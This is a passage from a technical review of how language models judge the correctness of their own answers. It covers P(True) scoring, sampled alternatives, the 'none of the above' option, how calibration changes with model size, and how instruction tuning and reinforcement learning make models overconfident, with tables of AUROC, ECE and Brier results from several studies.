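The base-rate odds come from the share of the model's answers that are right. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the content of this answer is evidence that it is right. If that ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of "True" and half of the model's answers on the test are right, the odds are 1 × 3 = 3, which is a probability of 0.75. If only a fifth are right, the base-rate odds fall to 0.25, and the final odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.43.

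Improving the estimate of the base rate multiplies the odds that each answer is true by the same factor. Like a constant preference for one option letter, this changes the calibration but not the ranking of answers. That is roughly the pattern from 2022. The fixed prompt has equal numbers of True and False verdicts, so it suggests a base rate of 50% for every task.

Kadavath and colleagues did not test this explanation. One could test it by changing the share of True verdicts among the solved cases and checking whether all the scores shift together. Solved cases might also teach a model to spread its scores more widely, which needn't change their order either.

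Twenty cases give only a rough idea of the base rate. If a model gets 60% of a test right, random sets of 20 will contain between 8 and 16 correct answers about 96% of the time, so the prompt could suggest an accuracy from 40% to 80%. The method also needs 20 answers to the same kind of question, already marked right or wrong. Someone with those answers could instead use them to rescale the scores afterwards, but with only 20, the rescaling would be imprecise too.

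### Counting answers or recognising a better one

Brainstormed alternatives could help a model partly by showing how often an answer recurs, since on many kinds of question the answers a model gives more often are more likely to be right. Even five samples give some indication of this frequency. If the model gives an answer 80% of the time, the chance that none of four further samples repeats it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, compared with 0.8⁴, or 41%, for an answer it gives 20% of the time.

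The list may also contain a better answer that the model can recognise. In one of the six fixed cases, the sentence is "I shot the ____ and it went swish", the proposed answer is "gun", and the ideas are gun, bullet, arrow, basketball and rifle. Each idea occurs once, so counting doesn't favour any of them, but the model can still reject "gun" if it recognises that "basketball" fits better.

The fixed prompt nevertheless encourages the model to count how often an answer appears. The proposed answer appears three times among the five ideas in each of the three examples marked True, and only once in each of the three marked False. A model that had learned only to accept frequent answers and reject rare ones would get all six right.

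The larger gain on short answers fits the idea that the model counts repeated answers, because two correct programs or worked solutions seldom have the same wording. It doesn't rule out recognition, since five long solutions are also harder to compare than five names. A direct test would keep the same answers in the list and change only how often each one appears. Kadavath and colleagues did not run such a test, but later studies that removed repeated answers from the list give some indirect evidence.

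### Letting the model choose among its own answers

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, used the alternatives to choose an answer as well as to judge it. They drew four samples per question at a temperature of 1 and removed duplicates. They then compared three procedures:

- **Sample and Select** lists the samples as lettered options. The model's most probable letter determines the answer, and the log-probability of that letter is the confidence score.
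- **Sample and Eval** asks about each sample separately, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. The sample with the highest probability of "Yes" becomes the answer, and that probability is its score. A variant also shows the model the other candidates.
- **Hybrid** picks the answer with Sample and Select, then asks the Yes/No question about it to get the score.

The Sample and Select score can make the model look less certain about a question when more of its samples are right. If two of the four samples are right, the model may split its probability between them and give each 0.5, whereas a single right sample may get 0.95. As with any lettered list, the score can also be high when every option is wrong.

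To deal with this, Ren and colleagues added "none of the above" to the list. The model's answer still had to be one of the samples, but a high probability for "none of the above" lowered that answer's score. In Sample and Select, they replaced the original score with the negative of this probability. In Hybrid, they subtracted this probability from the probability of "Yes".

The experiments tested Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3 on 817 TruthfulQA questions. They also tested PaLM 2 on 1,000 summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. OpenAI's interface returned too few token probabilities to test the "none of the above" option on GPT-3.

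| AUROC | PaLM 2, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM 2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample and Select | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sample and Select with "none of the above" | 0.73 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Sample and Eval | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sample and Eval with other candidates shown | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Hybrid | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 0.75 | not tested | 0.52 |

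Showing the other candidates made PaLM 2 worse at ranking its TruthfulQA answers, although it had helped with short answers in 2022. After PaLM 2 had criticised and rewritten its samples, showing the candidates again lowered the AUROC, from 0.71 to 0.65. The candidates helped a little with GPT-3 and on TL;DR, but all those values are close to what guessing would give. The TL;DR results also depend on an automatic grader that matched human ratings only 71% of the time.

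Adding a "None of the above" option turned a nearly useless score from Sample and Select into a good one on TruthfulQA. The order of the options doesn't explain why the original score was weak. When Ren and colleagues averaged the scores over every possible order, the AUROC fell from 0.53 to 0.52.

### The same procedures on newer models

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, repeated these procedures on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B and Ministral-3-3B. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, 1,531 from MMLU and 1,000 from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. They again drew four samples per question and discarded duplicates. They also computed P(True) for a single answer generated by taking the most probable token at every step.

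The table gives the AUROC for each model, averaged over the three question sets:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), single answer | 0.657 | 0.505 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.631 |
| Sample and Select | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.552 |
| Sample and Select with "none of the above" | 0.588 | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.584 | 0.657 |
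| Sample and Eval | 0.599 | 0.613 | 0.666 | 0.679 | 0.646 |
| Sample and Eval with other candidates shown | 0.589 | 0.630 | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.659 |
| Hybrid | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.696 | 0.633 |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 0.638 | 0.618 | 0.661 | 0.699 | 0.670 |

Including the other candidates in the prompt had no consistent effect on AUROC. Across the 15 pairings of a model with a question set, AUROC rose in seven and fell in eight, with an average change of −0.002. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, from 0.573 to 0.636. Gemma did worse on all three sets, falling from 0.715 to 0.650 on TruthfulQA.

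One would expect this if much of the benefit in 2022 came from counting how often an answer recurred, because removing duplicates hides that count. But the evidence is weak. The models, questions and prompts all differed from those of 2022, and discarding duplicates did not remove every repetition. In an example that Kapikiran and colleagues print, GPT-4.1 is asked which US state produces the most peaches. Three of the four candidate answers name California in different words, so the prompt still showed that most of the model's samples agreed.

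"None of the above" helped much more reliably. It raised the AUROC in 26 of 30 comparisons across all five models, including 11 of 12 for GPT-4.1 and Ministral, the largest and smallest models in the study. The average gain was 0.07 for Sample and Select and 0.02 for Hybrid. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in every case.

These gains are possible even though models are reluctant to choose "none of the above" on exam questions. A model can give the option a probability of 0.05 when all its samples are wrong and 0.001 when one is right, and that difference is enough to rank the answers. The resulting scores are not probabilities of being correct, and Hybrid's can be negative.

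Both studies report their AUROC as "Calibration-AUC", although it measures how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Neither reports an ECE, so their results can't show whether alternatives make the scores more accurate as probabilities. In both studies, the Yes/No question for TruthfulQA was whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a true but unhelpful answer could deserve a "No".

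Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can rank their own answers about as well as large ones. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 was far more accurate than Ministral (64% against 35% under Sample and Select), but Ministral had the higher AUROC under every procedure that asked the model to judge its own answers. These results call for some caution because GPT-OSS-120B decided which answers were correct, including its own.

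### Different procedures score different answers

The scores in the table are not all for the same answers, so the rows can't be compared directly. Sample and Eval uses the same Yes/No prompt as P(True) on a single answer, so any gap between them comes from the answers. The single answer is the model's default, while Sample and Eval keeps whichever of four samples the model rates highest.

Keeping the highest-rated sample can raise accuracy and lower the AUROC at the same time. Suppose a model answers two questions twice each:

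| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Right, score 0.7 | Wrong, score 0.4 |
| Question 2 | Wrong, score 0.8 | Wrong, score 0.2 |

Across all four samples, accuracy is 25%, and the right answer scores higher than two of the three wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Keeping only the best-rated sample for each question raises accuracy to 50% but lowers the AUROC to 0, because it removes the two wrong answers that the model rated below the right one (0.7) and keeps the one it rated above (0.8).

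GPT-4.1's results on MMLU fit this pattern. Its accuracy was 55.8% with the single answer and 63.8% with Sample and Eval, while the AUROC fell from 0.622 to 0.557. Choosing by self-evaluation can't explain all of the accuracy gain, because accuracy was still 62.6% when the researchers picked the sample with the highest sequence likelihood. That sample should often resemble the default answer, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

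GPT-OSS-120B shows the opposite pattern. Its single-answer AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.51 on all three question sets, no better than guessing, but the same Yes/No prompt gave 0.57 to 0.65 on the chosen samples. The paper doesn't explain this. Chance-level scores on every set may be due to a fault in how the researchers produced or read the verdicts.

Sample and Select picks the same answer as Hybrid, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the confidence score. Hybrid had the higher AUROC in 14 of the 15 pairings, which is good evidence that a separate Yes/No question gives a better confidence score than the probability of a chosen letter.

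### Judging each alternative separately

The methods so far either show the model all its alternatives in one prompt or leave them out of the score. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had the model judge each alternative in a separate prompt. They suspected that a model tends to accept a claim about an unfamiliar subject just because the claim is in its prompt. A model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 0.6 both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

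Such totals above 1 reveal the problem, and Matta and colleagues found the same incoherence on SimpleQA. Wang and Stengel-Eskin corrected for it by dividing the score of an answer by the total for all the candidates:

corrected score = P(True) of the answer / max(1, total P(True) of all candidates)

With the two birth years, the total is 1.2 and each score falls to 0.5. If the total is below 1, the score stays the same, because the list may lack a plausible alternative.

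The total is meaningful only if the candidates contradict each other. If a model gives 0.95 to "Paris" and to each of three paraphrases of it, dividing by the total of 3.8 lowers the correct answer's score to 0.25. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore reduced the weight of repeated or compatible candidates, using a small language-inference model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Without these weights, the correction performed worse than plain P(True). For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it raised ECE from 0.240 to 0.358 and lowered AUROC from 0.817 to 0.778.

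With the weights, the correction improved both measures for all six models in the researchers' main tables on short answers. The last column is for DINCO, which averages the corrected score with the share of samples that agree with the answer.

| Model and questions | ECE, plain | ECE, corrected | AUROC, plain | AUROC, corrected | AUROC, DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
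| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.762 |

Wang and Stengel-Eskin mostly found alternatives with beam search, which looks for several distinct, highly probable answers instead of drawing them at random. The corrected score therefore contains no information about how often an answer recurs, yet it ranked answers better than plain P(True) in all six cases. Adding the agreement among random samples improved the ranking again each time, so the judgements of rival answers and the frequency of an answer each carry some information that the other lacks. These results don't show how a model uses a list inside its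 prompt, because the researchers combined the scores outside the model.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that separate prompts for each candidate are essential, because a model that assigns confidences to a whole list can simply make them add up to 1. This removes the incoherence that indicates ignorance. The argument applies most directly to prompts that ask for a number for every candidate, which the 2022 prompt does not.

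Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, tested a simpler correction without the language-inference model. They converted the P(True) scores of an answer and its rivals into shares that add up to 1:

share(a) = exp(P(a) / τ) / Σ exp(P(x) / τ)

The sum includes the answer and all its alternatives, and τ is a temperature. On 2,000 questions from four datasets, the correction reduced the ECE of Llama 3.2-3B from 0.161 to 0.065. Only part of this reduction is evidence for self-generated alternatives, because the model generated alternatives, four per question, only when the question was open-ended. On multiple-choice questions, the alternatives were the options supplied with the question.

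The temperature, τ, also affects the result. Hedna and colleagues chose it for each model family after preliminary runs, using 0.7 for Llama 3.2-3B. At that value, an answer with four rivals can't score above 0.51, even if its P(True) is 1 and every rival's is 0. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering overconfident scores, which doesn't require knowing which rivals are plausible.

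Neither correction works for every model. Hedna and colleagues found that the shares were worse than Qwen 2.5-3B's stated confidence at every temperature they tried. They also found that DINCO had an ECE of 0.408 on Gemma 2-2B, compared with 0.256 for stated confidence.

### The number of model calls

The model must generate at least one more answer for each alternative, and some methods also need a judgement of each one. The table shows the number of calls for one question, assuming the model writes each alternative separately and there are no duplicates to remove.

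| Method | Answers written | Judgements | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain P(True) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 prompt with five samples, one judged | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Sample and Select, four samples | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sample and Eval, four samples | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Hybrid, four samples | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Separate judgements with four rivals | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Adding "None of the above" to Sample and Select requires no extra model calls, since it is only another line in the prompt. In Hybrid, it can also go in the same prompt that selects the answer. Anyone who already draws several samples can therefore add it with little extra compute.

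The calls require different amounts of computation because a judgement takes only one new token, plus reading the prompt, while an answer may run to hundreds of tokens. Wang and Stengel-Eskin ran DINCO with five random samples and five alternatives. They estimated that it needed 32% more computation than drawing ten samples and measuring their agreement, because the model also had to judge the alternatives.

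Worked examples add no model calls for each new question, but they make every prompt longer. Preparing 20 of them in the 2022 format takes 100 samples, five per example, and someone has to determine whether each of the 20 proposed answers is correct.

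## Whether larger and more capable models judge their answers better

Kadavath and colleagues gave the same self-evaluation prompts to all four of their base models, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that self-evaluation improved with size in almost all cases. They considered this non-trivial because the answers a model has to judge also get better as it grows. They also drew the stronger conclusion that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. If so, developers could use a model's judgements to supervise its own answers or those of other models, which the paper suggests as a next step.

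### The evidence from 2022

The stronger conclusion comes from comparing each model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on those it gave a P(True) above 0.5. Accuracy was substantially higher on the second group, and the gap widened as the models grew. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that self-evaluation improves relative to answering, in line with the intuition that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

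In another experiment, the cross-evaluation, models of each size judged answers from models of each size, and the researchers computed an AUROC for every pairing. Larger models were better judges, and every judge separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately when the answers came from smaller models. The AUROC also rose with size when each model judged only its own answers, even though the larger models' answers were harder to judge.

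The cross-evaluation separates the judge's skill from the difficulty of judging the answers, both of which affect a model's AUROC on its own answers. A weak model's mistakes may be blatant, while a strong model's mistakes are more likely to seem plausible to it. When different judges evaluate the same answers, any gap in AUROC comes from the judges.

### What a change in accuracy does by itself

The widening gap between the two accuracies is weaker evidence, because it can widen even if the model gets no better at checking its answers. Suppose a model gives a P(True) of 0.9 to 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and 0.2 to the rest. The table shows what happens if these percentages stay fixed while the model's accuracy changes.

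| Answers that are right | Right among those above 0.5 | Gain | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 points | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 64% | 24 points | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 91% | 11 points | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

As accuracy rises from 5% to 40%, the gain from accepting only answers with P(True) above 0.5 more than triples, and the Brier score and ECE improve. But the AUROC stays at 0.75, so the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

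The gain changes because accepting answers above the threshold multiplies the odds of being right by a fixed factor:

odds among accepted answers = overall odds × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

Here the factor is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 still leaves most accepted answers wrong when only 5% of answers are right, and there is little room for improvement when 80% are right. The gain is largest in between, so a model whose accuracy rises from very low to middling will show a widening gap even if its judgement does not improve. Several of the 2022 tasks were in this range, since the smaller models got almost every question wrong on GSM8K, HumanEval and arithmetic.

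The gain also depends partly on calibration. If nearly all of a model's scores are above the 0.5 threshold, the model accepts almost every answer, and the gain is close to zero however well the scores rank the answers. With the fixed prompt, nearly all of the 52-billion-parameter model's arithmetic scores were above 0.5.

Low accuracy can also make a model look good at judging its answers. A model that gets 2% of problems right and gives every answer a P(True) of 0.02 has a Brier score of about 0.02 and an ECE of zero. A model that gets half the problems right would need almost perfect judgement to match that Brier score. Kadavath and colleagues report that Brier scores on arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval did not improve with size as expected, because small models could score very well by calling nearly every answer false. They give the same explanation for the small models' good calibration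 on these tasks.

Accuracy can thus push the Brier score in either direction. If a model gives the same score q to every answer and a share a of its answers is right, then

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

With q at 0.9, the Brier score falls from 0.65 to 0.17 as accuracy rises from 20% to 80%. With q at 0.1, it rises from 0.17 to 0.65 over the same range. A more accurate model therefore gets a lower (better) Brier score when q is high, as it usually is in newer models, but a higher one when q is low.

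AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers in this way, although it becomes imprecise when there are very few of them. The cross-evaluation is therefore good evidence that the larger of these base models were better judges. It doesn't show that checking improved faster than answering, because AUROC and accuracy are on different scales, and a rise of 0.05 in AUROC can't be compared with a rise of five percentage points in accuracy.

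### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, measured how much accuracy distorts comparisons between newer models. Across 40 comparisons of two models on one set of questions, a bigger lead in accuracy tended to come with a bigger lead in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67 between the two differences. The researchers then compared the models in three ways that control for accuracy:

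- **Shared outcomes** keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models then have the same accuracy by construction. In the median comparison, 78% of the questions remained.
- **Reweighting** keeps all the questions but gives the more accurate model's wrong answers more weight and its right answers less, until its weighted accuracy equals that of the other model.
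- **Shared candidates** has both models judge the same pool of answers, which contains one answer from each of them. This closely resembles the cross-evaluation of 2022.

For reweighting, the weights are

right answer: a(less accurate) / a(more accurate)

wrong answer: (1 − a(less accurate)) / (1 − a(more accurate))

where a is the share of answers that a model gets right. On TriviaQA, Meta's Llama 3.1 got 59.9% of questions right with 8 billion parameters and 79.1% with 70 billion. Each right answer from the larger model therefore has a weight of 0.76, and each wrong one has a weight of 1.92. Before reweighting, the larger model had the better Brier score for P(True), 0.171 against 0.260. Afterwards its score was 0.295, worse than the smaller model's 0.260.

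The two figures for the 70-billion-parameter model also imply a mean squared P(True) of about 0.68 for its wrong answers, the same as if each had received a score of about 0.8. Since the model gave high scores to many of its wrong answers, its good raw result came largely from making fewer mistakes.

Yang and colleagues compared a small and a large model from each of three families: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They tested factual knowledge with FreshQA and TriviaQA, and reasoning and expert knowledge with GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro. The three families and five question sets give 15 comparisons for P(True).

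| Comparison | Larger model has the better Brier score | Larger model has the better ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Shared outcomes | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Reweighting | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Shared candidates | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

After reweighting, the larger GPT-OSS model had a better Brier score than the smaller one on four of the five question sets, the larger Qwen model on two, and the larger Llama model on none. With only three model families, it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

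Some of the reversals may be due to chance. The full study also covered stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and pairs of models that differed in how much they reasoned. Of its 720 comparisons, 265 reversed the raw ranking, and 122 of these reversals appeared in at least 95% of repeated resamplings of the questions. The published tables may also contain an error, since Llama 70B has identical raw results on LiveBench for P(True) and for stated confidence. Leaving out that pair doesn't change the pattern.

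The way the researchers read P(True) may also have affected the results. They used the raw probability of the letter for "True", without dividing it by the total probability of both answer letters. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on true and false statements in eight languages. Dividing by the total raised the average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69 and lowered the ECE from 0.34 to 0.21. If a small and a large model give different amounts of probability to other tokens, the raw probability could favour one of them for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

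Reweighting also makes the debatable assumption that the larger model's existing mistakes are representative of the extra mistakes it would make if it were less accurate. The larger model has already got the easier questions right, so its remaining mistakes are probably harder to recognise. Giving them almost twice the weight penalises the model for having mostly hard mistakes left. Comparing only shared outcomes has a similar drawback, because it drops the questions that only the larger model got right, where its extra knowledge would be most useful for judging.

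When both models judged the same candidates, the larger one won as often as it did on raw scores. This agrees with the 2022 cross-evaluation, and together they suggest that larger models are usually somewhat better at judging a given answer. The other two comparisons suggest that this skill often does not make their scores better calibrated once the advantage of higher accuracy is removed.

Larger models usually have better raw calibration figures, and much of the improvement comes from answering more questions correctly. Someone who will use a model on similar questions can still go by its raw ECE, since the benefit is real whatever its cause. But the advantage may not carry over to harder questions. If the larger model is less accurate on those and still gives its wrong answers high P(True) scores, its calibration will get worse.

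### Strong models that approve their own mistakes

In *The Riddle of Reflection*, Abhinav, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that one capable model almost never rejected its own answers. They collected 96 traditional riddles in each of seven Indian languages. One Hindi riddle asks for a place that has roads but no cars and cities but no houses, and the answer is a map. Five models answered every riddle under seven prompts, for a total of 4,704 answers per model. The researchers then showed each model the riddle and its answer and asked it to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer was correct.

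| Model | Riddles solved | Right answers confirmed | Wrong answers rejected | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 100% | 4.3% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% | 99.6% | 7.7% | 53.6% |
| Mistral Saba | 18.2% | 86.3% | 43.6% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.1% | 96.6% | 10.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 95.7% | 42.1% | 68.9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most riddles and approved all of its right answers, but it also approved more than 95% of its wrong ones. For a yes/no verdict, the average in the last column equals the AUROC, so Gemini's verdicts were barely better than guessing. Accepting only the answers it approved would have raised its accuracy from 39.1% to about 40.2%. The same filter would have raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy more, from 10.0% to about 15.4%, but still left it far below Gemini's.

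Abhinav and colleagues conclude that the better a model is at solving riddles, the worse it is at recognising its mistakes. Their results support this only loosely. Llama 4 Maverick was the second-weakest solver, yet it rejected 10.4% of its errors. They also call Scout's rejection rate the highest, although Mistral Saba's was higher. They tested only five models from three companies, which isn't enough to separate the effect of ability from differences in training.

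The study also counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected one. Riddles sometimes have more than one fitting answer, so a model could be marked wrong for approving a good alternative. A strong solver may produce more of these alternatives, which would make it look more overconfident than it is.

A written verdict also contains less information than P(True). Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong. It will write "Yes" almost every time, but a threshold of 0.95 would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The riddle study therefore shows that capable models can be badly overconfident about their mistakes, which is a failure of calibration. The study didn't record the models' token probabilities, which might still have ranked the answers well.

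### Ranking answers in later models

Results on discrimination in newer models are less encouraging than those of 2022, at least above a few billion parameters. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) uses AUROC to measure how well models distinguish their own right answers from wrong ones. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was close to chance, and one with 7 billion reached 0.78. From 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, most values lay between 0.73 and 0.83 with no steady rise, and the largest model scored 0.67 on one set of questions. Each measurement used only 200 questions, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

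Other studies have had mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also found a gain from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters among Qwen models, but no simple relationship between size and reliability across families. Kapikiran and colleagues found that AUROC hardly depended on size. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) reports that the AUROC of stated confidence generally rose between 4 and 120 billion parameters, but stated confidence is a different measure from P(True), and the models tested reason in writing before they answer.

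The flat results may be compatible with the finding that larger models are better judges. In the studies where AUROC did not rise steadily with model size, each model judged its own answers, so larger models had harder mistakes to detect. If their judgement improved about as fast as their mistakes became harder to detect, AUROC would stay the same.

Suppose a small model can recognise a wrong date only when it is off by at least a century, while a large model can do so when it is off by at least a decade. If half of the small model's wrong dates are off by a century or more, and half of the large model's by a decade or more, each model catches half of its own mistakes. But the large model would also catch the small model's errors of 20 or 50 years, which the small model misses.

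One way to test this explanation is to give models of different sizes the same statements, as Srey and colleagues did with Qwen and Gemma models. Larger models were often, but not always, better at telling true statements from false ones. As in 2022, the benefit of size seems clearer when the models judge the same material. However, the statements came from an existing collection, and a model may find it easier to spot a false statement someone else wrote than its own error.

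The evidence therefore suggests that larger models discriminate better between correct and incorrect answers when the set of answers is fixed. When each model judges its own answers, discrimination clearly improves from the smallest models to those of about 7 billion parameters, but there is little sign of a dependable gain beyond that. The base models of 2022, however, kept improving up to 52 billion parameters. Most of the later models had gone through instruction tuning, which may explain some of the difference.

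Very few public studies measure P(True) on the most capable models of 2026, and none in this comparison does. The closest case is GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that Kapikiran and colleagues used to represent frontier models. With a single answer per question, its P(True) had a higher AUROC than that of the 3-billion-parameter Ministral on TruthfulQA (0.71 against 0.57), but a slightly lower one on the other two question sets. The riddle study recorded only written verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Dai and Wang asked the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro for a number. Such measurements may be scarce partly because P(True) is hard to measure when a company doesn't return token probabilities.

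## What instruction tuning does to self-judgement, and attempts to repair it

Instruction tuning often begins with imitation, in which the model learns to predict the replies in example conversations. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes replies, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded replies more likely.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence because it favours certainty. To see why, suppose that 70% of a certain kind of answer are right, and that a model earns 1 point for a correct True/False verdict and nothing for an incorrect one. If it replies "True" with probability q, its expected reward is

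0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest when q is 1, so enough training would teach the model to reply "True" every time. The prediction loss used for base models is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.7, the true frequency.

Imitation also uses this second formula, but Xie and colleagues note that the formula favours calibration only if the training examples are representative. Most replies in example conversations present an answer as settled. This may be why instruction data alone made models overconfident on MMLU in the 2025 study of label smoothing.

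### Dividing the logits by 2.5

The first attempt at a repair was simply to raise the temperature. In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues examined versions of their models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. Calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5, which divides every logit by 2.5, largely restored it on three evaluations.

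For a True/False question with a normalised score, the temperature changes the odds of "True" as follows:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/2.5)

A score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes 0.86, or odds of about 6.3 to 1. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.71, 0.01 becomes 0.14, and 0.50 does not change.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the normalised scores, so the AUROC stays the same. Ranking answers by the raw probability of "True" can give a different order, because the temperature also changes the total probability of all the other tokens, by an amount that differs from prompt to prompt.

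The experiment did not test P(True) on a model's own answers. The researchers otherwise studied only base models, so the result shows only that a single temperature can repair the calibration of some tuned models on some questions. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

One such distortion is easy to find in later models. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on maths problems and measured its P(True) on the AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition for school students. The average score was 0.98, but only 34.7% of the answers were right. Raising the temperature moves scores toward 0.5 but never past it, so the average would be near 0.5 at best, still about 15 points too high. Fixing this would also require subtracting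 a constant from the logit difference, and choosing that constant requires some answers already marked right or wrong.

The AUROC on the same answers was 0.93, so the score ranked the answers very well even though it was nearly worthless as a probability. The test had only 30 questions, with ten answers to each, so part of the high AUROC may come from the model giving lower scores on the hardest problems.

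### Base and tuned versions of six models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how instruction tuning affects P(True). It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. To separate the effect of the training from the effect of the conversation format, it also tests each tuned model with and without its chat template, the formatting that marks which turns are the user's and which are the model's.

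First, they had the models choose among the lettered options and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised the ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. The chat template raised the ECE further, to 0.22.

They then proposed each of the four options in turn and read P(True). The table gives the ECE.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, chat template |
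|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 |
| Average | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |

Every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base version, with or without the template. The template improved the ECE of P(True) for three models and worsened it for the other three, so the poorer calibration comes mainly from the training.

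The size of the damage is harder to judge, because a low ECE was easy to get in this test. Only one proposed answer in four was right, so a model that gave every answer a probability of 0.25 would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021 and the same Brier score. It was well calibrated but had almost no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so tuning had little ability to damage. Llama 3.1 70B is a better example of a loss. Its base version had a Brier score of 0.099, far better than a constant could achieve, and after tuning the score rose to 0.183 with the chat template.

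### An answer in the model's own turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that tuned models are more confident in an answer when they appear to have given it themselves. To test this, they put the same answer either in the model's turn, as if the model had just replied, or in the user's turn with the question. Then they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

| Tuned model | Rise in P(True) for "own" answers | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's turn |
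|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.233 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.070 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.312 | 0.655 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.158 | 0.318 | 0.192 |
| Average | 0.158 | 0.288 | 0.190 |

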